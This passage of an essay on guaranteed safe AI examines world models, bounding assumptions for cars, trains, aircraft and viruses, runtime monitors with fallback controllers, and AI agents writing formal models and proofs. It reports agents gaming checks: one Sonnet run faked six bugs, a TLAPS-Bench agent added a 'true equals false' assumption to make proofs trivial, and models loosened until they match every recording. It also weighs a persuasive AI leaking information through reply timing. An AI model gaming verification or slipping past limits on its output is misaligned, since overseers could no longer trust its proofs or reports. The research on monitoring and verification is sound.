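Engineers can measure how quickly their own car responds and how hard it brakes, and those two values explain the whole difference between 103 and 39 metres. B is the hardest braking they assume from the car in front, which is someone else's. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should choose B because it determines what drivers may assume about one another. With no limit on B, the rear car has to treat every car in front as if it were standing still, and the gaps grow to 159 and 95 metres. Germany's rules for automated vehicles allow a car to assume that the one in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s², and the gaps would then be 114 and 50 metres.

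The engineers' association IEEE published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. For common situations such as following a car or approaching a crossing, it lists the quantities a safety model has to limit, including speed, braking and response time. An overview of the draft standard (IEEE, 2022) gives the limits as symbols, without values. A companion guide, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), describes ways to find and check values.

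The standard covers behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which it defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This leaves out events that are possible but very rare, so a model can meet the standard without being a sound over-approximation of traffic. The group that developed the standard left out such events deliberately. Jack Weast of Intel, who helped develop it and co-wrote the paper with Koopman, said in Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* that the group had to give up on perfect safety, which would have meant cars moving at 5 miles an hour or not at all.

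The bound chosen for pedestrian speed greatly affects how cautiously a car must drive. In a literature review for the standard, top speeds ranged from 1.8 m/s for people walking in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for someone running, which is about the fastest anyone has ever sprinted. A car that allowed for 12.4 m/s would have to be ready for anyone within 12 metres of its path to be in front of it a second later. Researchers can measure how often people run at various speeds, but deciding which speeds are rare enough for a car to ignore is a choice about acceptable risk.

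### Bounds too loose to use

A limit has to hold in the worst conditions the model covers, which for cars can include ice. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps between cars at 25 m/s with a response time of half a second. If the front car brakes at up to 1g (9.8 m/s²) and the rear car can brake at 0.6g or more, the safe gap is about 40 metres. If ice might cut the rear car's braking to 0.05g, the safe gap is about 695 metres. A car that used one set of limits for all roads would have to keep 695 metres back even on dry roads.

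One proposal divides driving conditions into many small domains, such as dry flat road or icy hill, each with its own limits and its own proof. This makes the required gaps between cars practical, but the guarantee then depends on the car recognizing which domain it is in. Under the proposal, the car would assume possible ice before crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it had detected none. Someone has to know that bridges freeze before the rest of the road and write that into the rule for switching domains.

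Splitting conditions does not always help. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it, so it is impossible to prove in a sound model that the car is never in a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a car could avoid such situations only by staying parked. They instead changed the specification to promise only that the car never causes an accident. A modeller whose limits are too loose can therefore tighten them and risk being wrong, split the conditions and risk choosing the wrong set, or settle for a weaker guarantee.

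### Viruses and persuasion

Ammann applies the same reasoning to biology in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. To guarantee that a virus won't infect a person, she argues, it is enough to show that the virus can't get into human cells, so the whole-body simulation that Dickson described isn't needed. A modeller would check whether any protein of the virus could interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. If none could, the modeller wouldn't need to model anything else inside the body. The check would also reject some helpful gene therapies, because it over-approximates the danger. Ammann says that the wider scheme she builds on this check is beyond current abilities.

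The argument makes the problem much smaller. For a virus with 10 proteins and a body with 3,000 kinds of surface protein, there would be 30,000 pairs to check, each within a tiny patch of membrane, instead of trillions of cells to simulate for years. But the result is sound only if the list of surface proteins is complete, every doubtful pair counts as dangerous, and nothing can enter by a route that checking pairs would miss. These are claims about biology that would have to hold even for viruses nobody has seen.

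In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations tight enough to be informative are feasible, and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter answered that the field was young and that ARIA was funding projects that should serve as tests. The call for physical applications that ARIA cancelled might have produced such a demonstration. The following distance for cars is an informative limit with a machine-checked proof, so Hatfield-Dodds overstates his case. But the example also partly supports him, because the practical distance of 39 metres depends on a limit on the front car's braking that some cars exceed. Without that limit, the distance rises to 95 metres.

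A different commenter asked how anyone could write a sound over-approximation of human psychology, so that a persuasive AI could not exploit it. One suggestion was to limit how much the AI can say. If each use of the AI conveys a single yes or no, and people are safe from any message shorter than N answers, they can safely use it fewer than N times. But its proposer admitted that nobody knows a good value for N. Even 20 answers allow more than a million possible sequences, and the limit is sound only if none of them could lead the person to do something disastrous. The AI could also convey information in other ways, such as by how long it takes to reply.

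A car's mechanics limit what a driver can do to the traffic behind, whatever the driver is thinking. There is no known comparable limit on what someone might do after a conversation. Ammann excludes problems that depend on individual behaviour, which covers this case, though she allows for behaviour that averages out over many people.

### What bounding leaves to judgment

Bounding outcomes makes some judgment unnecessary. People can use the following distance without a theory of why drivers brake. But they still rely on the claim that nothing outside the limits can happen, which ordinary experience tests less well than it tests a forecast. A daily forecast of the duckweed's weight can be checked every day, whereas a million journeys on which no car braked harder than 8 m/s² are little evidence about a car whose driver fitted racing tyres last week.

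Physics can sometimes supply the limit. For example, textbooks explain how friction between tyre and road restricts how hard a car can brake. But Koopman and colleagues point out that some tyre materials grip well enough for braking to exceed 1g, so even this limit requires an assumption about which tyres people use. They also list events that would violate the proof's assumptions even though the formula is correct. A boulder could fall on the road and stop the front car dead, or a lorry could spill its load. The front car could also slide backwards down an icy hill, or swerve aside to reveal a much slower car.

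Making such a list takes wide experience of roads more than deep theory, and the paper cites YouTube videos for the sliding car and the eels. An AI well behind the frontier might produce a similar list, since people have already described most such events. But no procedure shows that the list is complete. Bounding outcomes makes the modeller's task much easier where physics or engineering already restricts what can happen. For viruses, it replaces one enormous scientific question with many smaller ones. It也 leaves the hardest question about persuasion, the value of N, unanswered.

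### Monitors and fallback controllers

Because a limit may be wrong, engineers can add a runtime monitor. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, which derives the monitor from the model that was proved safe. The monitor is a formula that compares each measurement with the previous one. While the formula holds, the system has behaved as the model allows, and the safety proof applies. If the formula fails, a simpler fallback controller takes over.

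The fallback can also remove the need to prove anything about the main controller. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which a complex controller drives while the gap is larger than the RSS distance, and a simple one brakes when it is not. The proof has to cover only the simple controller and the rule for switching. Ammann suggests a similar design for advanced AI, in which a verifier would check only that the AI's next couple of steps leave the system in a state from which the fallback can recover. The world model would also have less to cover, because it would not need to follow the AI's plans far into the future.

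Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. But it would still be useful, because the guarantee holds only while the model is valid, and the monitor checks whether it still is. He is right, though, that relying on a monitor means admitting that the limits might fail.

The harder problem is detecting a violation early enough to correct it. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that a computer can suspend faulty software, but nobody can reverse a car's motion and try something else. A monitor that waited until two cars were a foot apart would raise the alarm too late to prevent a crash, so it has to check the stopping distance. It can catch a bad command from the controller before it reaches the brakes, and the fallback can then replace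 the command without any harm, but an error in the world model shows up only in its physical effects. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the fallback would restore safety if it acted from the moment the violation began, but a sensor registers the violation only after that moment.

Suppose the front car brakes at 9 m/s² when the model assumed at most 8. The rear car, 39 metres behind, now needs a gap of 45 metres if it brakes at the planned 6. A monitor that detected the error and triggered braking at 7 would prevent a collision, if the car could brake that hard. But if the front car hits a boulder and stops instantly, the rear car needs a gap of 95 metres. Even if the monitor detects this immediately, the rear car can still be travelling at 26 m/s when it hits.

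Monitors also depend on what the sensors can detect. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) guarantees recovery from a fault in a robot's perception only if the monitor catches the fault. IEEE's standard on driving assumptions doesn't cover perception errors.

Some false assumptions cause no mismatch between a model and a car's readings until it is too late. A car that drives from dry road onto ice at a steady speed may give readings that match the model perfectly, because the model is wrong only about how the car will brake. If the ice reduces its braking to 1 m/s², the safe gap rises from 39 metres to about 440. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car could test its brakes from time to time, but this would reveal the ice only if the car was on it during a test.

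## Writing down settled science and modelling open questions

Textbooks already explain how friction limits braking, and manuals describe how memory chips store data. When a world model needs only this kind of knowledge, most of the work is formalizing it. AI is now very good at formalizing mathematics. It is less reliable at deciding how to describe an existing computer system, and it has the least established knowledge to draw on where scientists still disagree about how something works.

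### Accepted mathematics

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected rewriting it in Lean to take years. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days. Anthropic reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines and used 29,500 intermediate theorems.

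The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof that mathematicians had already published. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who set up the project, occasionally told them what to do next, with instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform that Peng had helped design, which tracks the dependencies between theorems. Their AI model was roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which found an adequate structure for fewer than half of the simulated systems in Unsatz. An AI can therefore be excellent at formalization but unreliable at choosing a model's structure.

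The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is much longer, and originally filled about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that put the whole proof into Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 people in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and show the plan they gave the agents at the start, which drew on 139 papers and books.

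The agents also found 34 places where the published record needed more than a minor correction. The most serious was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site, reports that a claim in a 1986 proof fails for one group, and that Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon on a repair. Researchers at Tsinghua University had been formalizing parts of the same classification with a system called FormaTheoria. Han (2026), in China Science Daily, writes that the system found conflicting definitions in two classic sources, and that it stops and refers doubtful passages to a person. Formalizing even accepted mathematics takes some expert judgment when the published version is wrong.

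People also have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. A plausible two-line version of the theorem covers all natural numbers a, b and c. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

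The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is far harder to check, because it rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 that fit no general pattern. He thinks the best evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

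The proof doesn't help in this way with a world model. The tank proof succeeds even if the real pipe can deliver more than the model allows. A world model also has more parts that need checking. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found that the intermediate theorems in Anthropic's proof do not always match those in the papers behind it. These mismatches do no harm, because Lean checked that the theorems lead to the right final statement. In a world model, every equation the proof uses is a claim about the world, and an error in any of them can make the conclusion false.

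### Textbook physics and chemistry

Physicists have begun to formalize physics in Lean. PhysLean, a library started by the physicist Joseph Tooby-Smith, collects definitions and theorems from physics. In chemistry, *Formalizing Chemical Physics Using the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bobbin et al., 2024) formalizes two standard theories of how gas molecules stick to a surface. Bobbin and colleagues found that Lean required mathematical conditions that the original papers had not stated.

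The simpler theory, which Irving Langmuir published in 1918, shows what those conditions look like. Let θ be the share of places on the surface that hold a molecule, and p the pressure of the gas. Molecules land on empty places at the rate k₁p(1 − θ) and leave at the rate k₂θ. When the two rates balance,

k₁p(1 − θ) = k₂θ,

so

θ = Kp/(1 + Kp), where K = k₁/k₂.

If K is 1 per bar, half the surface is full at 1 bar and three quarters at 3 bar.

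The derivation divides by k₂, so it needs the condition that k₂ isn't zero. A chemist would hardly mention this, since molecules always leave at some rate. But Lean treats any number divided by zero as zero. If k₂ were zero, K would also be zero and the formula would give an empty surface, whereas the balance equation gives a full one. The theorem is false without the condition, so Lean will not accept a proof until someone adds it.

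The other theory lets molecules pile up in layers. Its derivation sums the infinite series 1 + x + x² + …, where x is the pressure divided by the pressure at which the gas turns to liquid. The sum is finite only if x is below 1. For a typical surface, the formula gives a reasonable two layers or so at x = 0.5, but about minus five layers at x = 1.2. A chemist would see that minus five is absurd, but a verifier would use the number like any other unless the model included the condition on x.

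Lean therefore makes the mathematical assumptions explicit. The scientific assumptions are in the first equation, which treats all sites on the surface as identical, allows at most one molecule at each, and ignores any attraction between neighbouring molecules. Lean would accept the proof even if none of these assumptions held for the real surface. Listing them doesn't take a great scientist, since a chemist can find them in a textbook, but somebody has to find out whether they hold for the surface being modelled.

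Tests of AI in formal physics have mostly left out the choice of equation. LeanPhysBench, a set of 200 textbook and competition problems published in 2025, provides a finished formal statement of each problem, and the AI only has to prove it. Claude Sonnet 4 proved 35 per cent of them. AI models have since become much better at proofs in Lean, but a higher score would still not show that they can choose the right equation for a real surface.

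### Computer systems that already exist

A modeller can read a particular database's code and run it as often as necessary, though no textbook describes exactly what it does. The difficulty is deciding which of its thousands of details to keep. *SYSMOBENCH* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking language models to model eleven real systems in TLA+, a language that describes a system by its variables and the steps that can change them.

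Software scored each result in four ways. It checked whether the syntax was valid, and then how many of the model's steps ran without errors. It measured conformance, which is how many of the real system's recorded actions the model could reproduce. It also counted how many required properties, or invariants, held in the model. For example, one invariant for a lock is that two parts of a program never hold it at once.

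The table shows the results for an operating system lock, which is the simplest system, and for Etcd Raft, which keeps copies of data consistent across several computers.

| Language model | Lock: conformance | Lock: invariants | Etcd Raft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 8% conformance, 69% of invariants |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 100% | Invalid syntax |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 86% | Invalid syntax |
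| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 100% | Invalid syntax |

These scores are for models that the AI wrote directly from the code. A procedure that translated the code statement by statement raised Claude's scores on Etcd Raft to 15 and 92 per cent. On another system, a queue shared between computers, all four language models used this procedure to write models that ran perfectly and satisfied every invariant, but had zero conformance because they reproduced none of the queue's recorded actions. Anyone who looked only at the invariants would have concluded, without good evidence, that the queue was safe.

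In the benchmark, the researchers also made some of the choices for the AI. For each system, they listed actions the model had to include and details it should leave out. The Etcd Raft task, for example, required leader elections and excluded changes to the set of computers taking part.

Ten months later, *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave most of these choices to AI agents. The system reads the code, its documentation and past bug reports, and works out which properties should hold. It then keeps the details that affect those properties. For a data structure called a hash map, it modelled the slots that hold the entries but left out the function that assigns entries to slots, because no property depended on it.

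The properties themselves are easy to get wrong. In the textbook version of Raft, a computer reports a change as committed only once most of the computers have saved it to permanent storage. Specula found that MongoDB, a widely used database, can be set to report this as soon as most of them hold the change in memory. The designers chose a weaker guarantee in return for speed. A model that correctly formalized the textbook version would therefore have been wrong for MongoDB.

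Specula compares its model with recordings of the running code and repairs any mismatch. But an agent can pass this check by loosening the model until it allows anything. In a leader election, for example, a model that lets every computer vote for any candidate will match every recording. It is still a sound over-approximation, but it is too loose to prove that only one leader wins. So Specula also checks the invariants, which fail if the model is too loose. When an invariant fails, an agent tries to reproduce the failure in the real code, which shows whether the fault is in the system or the model.

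With Claude Opus 4.8, Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. It typically took under four hours and $57 per system. The same researchers had earlier spent months on a model. They also compared AI models on five systems, measuring quality with SysMoBench.

| Set-up | Overall quality | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone | 81% | 2 |
| Opus 4.8 with Specula | 100% | 62 |
| Sonnet 4.6 with Specula | 93% | 10 |
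| Haiku 4.5 with Specula | 47% | 0 |

This is some of the most direct evidence on how capable the modeller has to be. With a good procedure, the mid-sized Sonnet beat the larger Opus working without it, but found only a sixth as many bugs as Opus using the same procedure. Sonnet also faked six bugs by putting the running system into states it was not allowed to create. The work does not require the newest AI, though, since Anthropic has already replaced Opus 4.8 with stronger models.

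Finding bugs is easier than supporting a safety proof. If an agent reproduces a bug in real code, the bug is real even if the model that led to it is poor. A proof fails if the model leaves out a single relevant behaviour, and recordings cover only what the system has done so far. Cheng and colleagues accept that nothing guarantees their models are complete.

Proofs about such systems are also still difficult. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can prove properties of finished TLA+ models. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of 70. In one run, an agent added an assumption equivalent to "true equals false", from which anything follows. The researchers now prevent agents from changing the model or adding assumptions. An AI that writes both the world model and the proof would need similar supervision, because it could make any proof easy by adding a convenient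 false assumption.

### Biology and society

At the start of 2020, scientists had not settled how COVID-19 spread. The World Health Organization advised that it spread mainly through close contact and droplets that soon fall to the ground, while other scientists argued that it also travelled through the air. A modeller could have formalized either view without making a mistake. A verifier might have proved that people who stay three metres apart never infect one another in a model with droplets alone, but no such proof exists for a model with both routes, which was the cautious choice. Only evidence about the virus could justify leaving out the airborne route.

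AI has nevertheless done very well at one kind of epidemic modelling, forecasting. In *An AI System to Help Scientists Write Expert-Level Empirical Software*, Aygün and colleagues (2025) at Google had a language model repeatedly rewrite forecasting programs. Their system scored each version on past data and built on the best ones. It produced 14 programs that predicted US COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the official combined forecast, which merges the work of many expert teams.

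The score rewards forecasts that are both narrow and right. Suppose a program gives an 80 per cent chance that a state will have between 90 and 130 hospital admissions. The forecast's penalty is the width of the range, 40, plus ten times the distance by which the true number falls outside it. If 140 people are admitted, the penalty is 40 + 100 = 140. A wider range of 80 to 150 would have had a penalty of only 70. The full score combines the penalties for several such ranges.

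A program can do well on this measure without representing how the disease spreads. If weekly admissions rise from 100 to 120 to 144, a program that continues the trend will predict 173 for the next week. It would predict the same if the government had closed every school the day before. A world model has to predict what happens after each action the AI might take, and a forecast based on the trend doesn't take actions into account. A good average score also doesn't limit the error in the worst week, which is what matters if a hospital has 200 beds.

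The method worked because every version could be scored against past events. That isn't possible for policies nobody has tried or events that have never happened. In a reply to Omohundro's *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), Jobst Heitzig raised a related doubt about whether probabilities suit human behaviour or unique disasters. He thought it more natural to plan for the worst case. For an epidemic, that means setting bounds on how fast people could infect one another, and those bounds have to come from the same disputed biology.

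### Applications that need only settled knowledge

Several uses of guaranteed safe AI need models that rely mostly on settled science. To prove that a program never writes outside its own part of memory, a modeller needs the program's code and the processor's manual. To keep a power line below its rated load, an engineer can use nineteenth-century laws of current, measurements of the line and a limit on demand. AI well short of superintelligence can already do much of the work of writing these models.

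Even these applications can raise open scientific questions if someone is trying to defeat the proof. The manual's account of memory was settled knowledge until original research on hardware uncovered the Rowhammer attack. Building a model that has to withstand a very capable AI may require doing the same kind of research before the AI does.

A designer can sometimes avoid an open question by changing what the system is allowed to do. Under Omohundro's rule, a DNA synthesis machine makes only signed sequences, so the proof doesn't have to cover the biology. The people who sign the sequences still have to assess it.

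## Verified models of aircraft collision avoidance and train control

For trains and aircraft, experts have already built the kind of world model that guaranteed safe AI needs, with machine-checked proofs. The science was mostly settled before they began, so these projects show how much judgment modeling still takes when there is no new physics to discover.

The models are hybrid systems, written in a language called differential dynamic logic. A typical statement has the form

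assumptions → [system] safe,

which means that if the assumptions hold at the start, every possible run of the system is safe. The system in brackets is a short program whose steps can include differential equations. For a train, the program might be: choose any acceleration between two limits, move according to Newton's laws for up to a second, and repeat any number of times. The program leaves the acceleration open, as in the proof about following distances between cars. A program called KeYmaera X checks the proofs and finds many of the steps itself.

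### A train that has to stop in time

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a standard for controlling trains across Europe. In its most advanced form, a radio centre tells each train how far it may go, and an onboard computer brakes if the train gets too close to that limit. Platzer and Quesel (2009), in *European Train Control System*, proved that trains cannot collide if each stays on its own stretch of track and the stretches never overlap. This let them model one train and its radio centre instead of a whole network.

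Their train has a speed v, accelerates at up to A and brakes at b. Its computer may take up to ε seconds to react. The worst case is the same as for the rear car in the formula for a safe gap: the train accelerates for all of that time and only then brakes. The computer therefore has to act at this distance from the limit:

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

For a train at 40 m/s (144 km/h), with b = 0.8 m/s², A = 0.5 m/s² and ε = 1 second, this is 1,000 + 1.625 × 40.25 = 1,065 metres.

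The official specification does not state this condition. Platzer and Quesel based the outline of their model on the specification and found that the outline alone allowed collisions. They used the logic to reduce "the train stays within its limit" to a condition on its current speed and distance. They write that the result was not obvious from the model, though easy to explain afterwards. Formal tools helped them find the missing condition, but only after they had decided to include reaction time in the model.

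They also proved that the condition is exact, so with any shorter distance, the train passes its limit in at least one run of the model. Another proof shows that the added conditions do not stop trains from reaching their destinations, which a safety proof alone cannot establish because a train that never moves is also safe.

If wet rails cut the braking rate b to 0.6, the train needs 1,407 metres to stop. A computer still set to 0.8 won't brake until the train is 1,065 metres from its limit, so despite the proof, the train will pass that limit at about 20 m/s in the worst case.

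Platzer and Quesel allowed for such errors in a second version, in which wind, friction or an imperfect engine can raise the acceleration above the commanded value by up to u. The formula then replaces b with b − u and A with A + u. With u = 0.2, the computer acts at 1,421 metres, which is enough for the wet rails but makes the train brake about 355 metres earlier on dry days too. The proof holds for any u smaller than b, so the railway still has to find the right value by testing brakes in bad weather.

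*Online Verification of Control Parameter Calculations in Communication Based Train Control System* argued in 2011 that the model was static, included few of the parameters that real control functions use, and did not treat the train as working in an open environment.

### Adding slopes and air brakes

The European model also assumes level track. On a 1 per cent downhill slope, gravity adds about 0.1 m/s², and the train in the example needs 1,214 metres instead of 1,065. Freight trains also brake gradually, because their brakes work by air pressure, which takes time to spread along the train. Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, warn that a controller can be unsafe despite a proof of safety if the model leaves out slope or the gradual build-up of the brakes.

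*Case Study*, an overview of the train proofs, describes an intermediate model from 2017 that had air brakes but only flat ground. The 2022 model includes all the forces in a model from the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which paid for the work:

mass × acceleration = engine − brakes − slope − curves − resistance.

Resistance follows an empirical formula, the Davis equation, with terms for the train's weight, its number of axles, its speed and the square of its speed. The coefficients come from test runs and published standards.

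Once the forces were chosen, the difficult decisions were how to simplify them for the proof. The exact solution for the train's motion contains tangent functions, and no general procedure can settle every statement about such functions. Kabra and colleagues therefore looked for simpler formulas that never underestimate the stopping distance. They could safely ignore curves and air resistance, which only slow a train. A slope can speed it up, so they assumed the steepest downhill slope that the railway permits. They also counted only the braking force available immediately. The resulting controller was safe but braked too early.

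The researchers then made it less cautious. The train carries a map of the track, and railways limit how abruptly a slope can change, so the slope a few seconds ahead can't be very different from the present one. But how far the train will travel in those seconds depends on its speed, which depends on the slope. So they used the steepest slope to set a rough limit on speed, then used that speed to set a tighter limit on the slope. They could have repeated this, but each round would have added work to the proof for a smaller gain.

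In a simulation, a loaded freight train entered a dip at 60 miles an hour. An existing braking algorithm with a generous safety margin stopped it 616 metres short of its limit, about twice the 305 metres that the performance target allows. Without the margin, the train overshot the limit by about 3 metres. The verified controller stopped it 101 metres short. The more detailed model therefore made the train more efficient without giving up the proof. However, the simulation used the model's equations of motion, so it did not test whether those equations were accurate.

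The proof excludes trains whose locomotives are too weak to hold them on the steepest slope. In another simulation, such a train stood on a 3 per cent slope and rolled downhill until its air brakes had built up enough force. The researchers list this assumption, but a railway would have to check that each train's locomotives are strong enough.

Railway engineers knew about slopes and air brakes long before 2009, when Platzer and Quesel wrote that highly detailed train models were difficult to use directly in verification. The difficulty of the proof, rather than missing science, therefore seems to have delayed a more realistic model.

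### Two aircraft on a collision course

ACAS X is a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for large aircraft. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend, or avoid doing one of these. The advice comes from a huge table of scores, which an optimization program calculated in advance to prevent near collisions while disturbing pilots as little as possible. In a near collision, the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

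Proving the table safe entry by entry was impractical, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues built a separate model of flight in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). For each piece of advice, they proved from which positions and speeds a pilot who follows it will avoid a near collision. A computer then compared these safe regions with the table.

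The model allows a range of pilot responses. After most advice, the pilot has up to 5 seconds to respond and must then accelerate up or down at a quarter of g or more, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For stronger follow-up advice, the pilot has up to 3 seconds and must accelerate at a third of g or more. Until the pilot responds, the aircraft may accelerate the wrong way at up to a third of g. After that, it must reach the advised climb rate but may exceed it. The response times and required accelerations come from earlier research for the design of ACAS X.

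This freedom has a large effect on the safe regions. Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same height, and the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more. A pilot who flies level for 5 seconds and then obeys will be 100 feet above the intruder after about 10.5 seconds. The proof also has to cover a pilot who first descends as hard as the model permits, and who will need about 30 seconds to reach the same separation.

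In the model, the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and never reacts. The pilot's own aircraft cannot turn, and its sensors are perfect. Jeannin and colleagues defend the assumption of straight flight by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time, and they acknowledge that it limits their result. The model is therefore a cautious over-approximation of the pilot's vertical movements but not of the intruder's. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) later treated the encounter as a game in which the intruder can also make decisions.

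### Fifteen billion counterexamples

Jeannin and colleagues first compared the safe regions with 4,461,600 head-on situations in a 2014 version of the table. The advice failed in 44,306 of them, about 1 per cent. Different advice would have passed in 32,782 of these, and in the rest the intruder was too close for any advice to work.

The next check covered all 648 billion situations listed in a newer version of the table. Assuming pilots took 3 seconds to respond, 97.7 per cent of the situations were "safe or unresolvable". This figure includes situations in which no advice would have passed, so it is not a safety rate. The other 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion, were counterexamples, in which the table's advice failed but different advice would have passed.

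In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing at 1,980 feet a minute. The intruder is 600 feet higher, descending at 1,500 feet a minute, and will arrive in 20 seconds. If neither changes course, they will pass about 560 feet apart vertically. The table's advice is not to climb, but if the pilot levels off, they will pass only about 30 feet apart.

The designers had already found this fault through simulation and were correcting it. In a similar case, the comparison led the designers to begin improving the estimates of when the aircraft would meet, after the investigation traced the bad advice mainly to errors in those estimates.

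But the designers regarded many of the counterexamples as false alarms. ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later if necessary, whereas the model assumed the pilot would follow the first advice forever. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore relaxed the test so that advice passed if later advice could still prevent a near collision. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly pilots responded and how sharply they could accelerate. The team turned some of these into test encounters for the designers.

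The team's first safe regions set too strict a requirement on the initial advisory. The proofs were correct, so the team could not have found this problem with the prover. They learned of it from people who knew how ACAS X was meant to work.

The later comparison took about eight days on a cluster of ten computers, but it still didn't prove ACAS X safe. It checked only the situations listed in the table, while real encounters usually fall between them, where ACAS X blends the scores of neighbouring entries. Jeannin and colleagues therefore describe it as a thorough test of the table, not a verification. Their theorem about safe regions doesn't depend on the table, so it has outlasted the version they checked. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses the theorem to show how engineers can restructure a verified model without proving everything again.

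### Modelling effort and proving effort

The table compares the choices and the work in the three projects.

| | European trains | Freight trains | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main choices | One train, level track, limits on acceleration and reaction time | All the FRA's forces, with cautious limits on slope and braking | Straight flight, limits on the pilot's response, a passive intruder |
| Who made them | Platzer and Quesel, starting from the official specification | The FRA's model supplied the forces; Kabra and colleagues chose the simplifications | Jeannin and colleagues, with pilot figures and later criticism from the designers |
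| Evidence | Newton's laws; users supply the values for their own trains | Test runs, standards and track maps | Newton's laws, earlier research on pilots, and the usual behaviour of aircraft |
| Modelling work | Repeated correction of an unsafe outline | Four successive controllers, with formulas designed by hand | Safe regions worked out by hand from geometry, then revised |
| Proving work | Six of 12 proofs needed no human help; the hardest needed 19 interventions | Long proofs, one with 14 conditions that had to hold throughout a run | Mostly simplifying arithmetic with up to 18 variables |

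The papers measure proofs in steps, interventions or computing time but don't give the hours spent on modelling, so the effort spent on modelling and on proof can't be compared exactly. For the European trains, modelling clearly took more thought than the main safety proof, which the prover completed by itself in about four minutes. The hardest proof in that project checked the modelling by showing that the simple train model could reproduce every motion of a more detailed model with a standard speed controller.

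In the other two projects, modelling is harder to separate from proof, because expertise in proof influenced how the researchers described the world. Kabra and colleagues had to choose limits on the stopping distance that were both physically sound and simple enough to prove. In a 2023 talk, *Train Verification and Control Envelope Synthesis*, Kabra labelled an overview of the train work "Human Effort Intensive" and pointed towards automation. Jeannin and colleagues first tried to prove their safe regions from explicit formulas, which was much harder than starting from a general description of the aircraft's path. They then proved the two forms equivalent.

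### AI as the modeller

AI can now write some formal models of motion. In *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) call writing physical models a bottleneck in verification. They gave three OpenAI models 20 university-level problems about motion and asked them to express each situation in a version of differential dynamic logic that also covers games. A checker tested whether each result implied the known answer. With five attempts per problem, GPT-4o succeeded on 20 per cent, GPT-4.1 on 45 per cent and o3 on 70 per cent. The best attempts at the six problems that no model solved may have been right but were too complicated for the checker.

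Even these problems need more than translation. In one, an object covers half a distance at speed v₀. It spends half of the remaining time at v₁ and the other half at v₂. Its average speed is

2v₀(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₀ + v₁ + v₂),

or 15 m/s if the three speeds are 10, 20 and 40. A faulty formal version allowed the object to spend no time on any part of the journey. It then never moved, and every average speed counted as correct. After the researchers had fixed this, the model still didn't match the textbook until they added conditions that the textbook had left out, such as that the distance is not zero.

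The test covers only part of a modeller's job, since each problem states what moves, how fast and when the speed changes. An AI modelling a freight train from scratch would have to account for the time air takes to travel along the brake pipe without being told to. It would also have no answer to check against, though engineers could compare its predictions with test runs. All three language models are several generations old, and the newer ones did much better than GPT-4o, so current models would probably solve more of the problems.

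AI is also taking over some of the proving. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to prove theorems in KeYmaera X and works across five case studies without special engineering for any of them. Easier proofs could improve the models too, because experts would have less reason to leave out a force to keep a proof manageable, though they would still need to know that the force exists.

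### Settled mechanics and orderly surroundings

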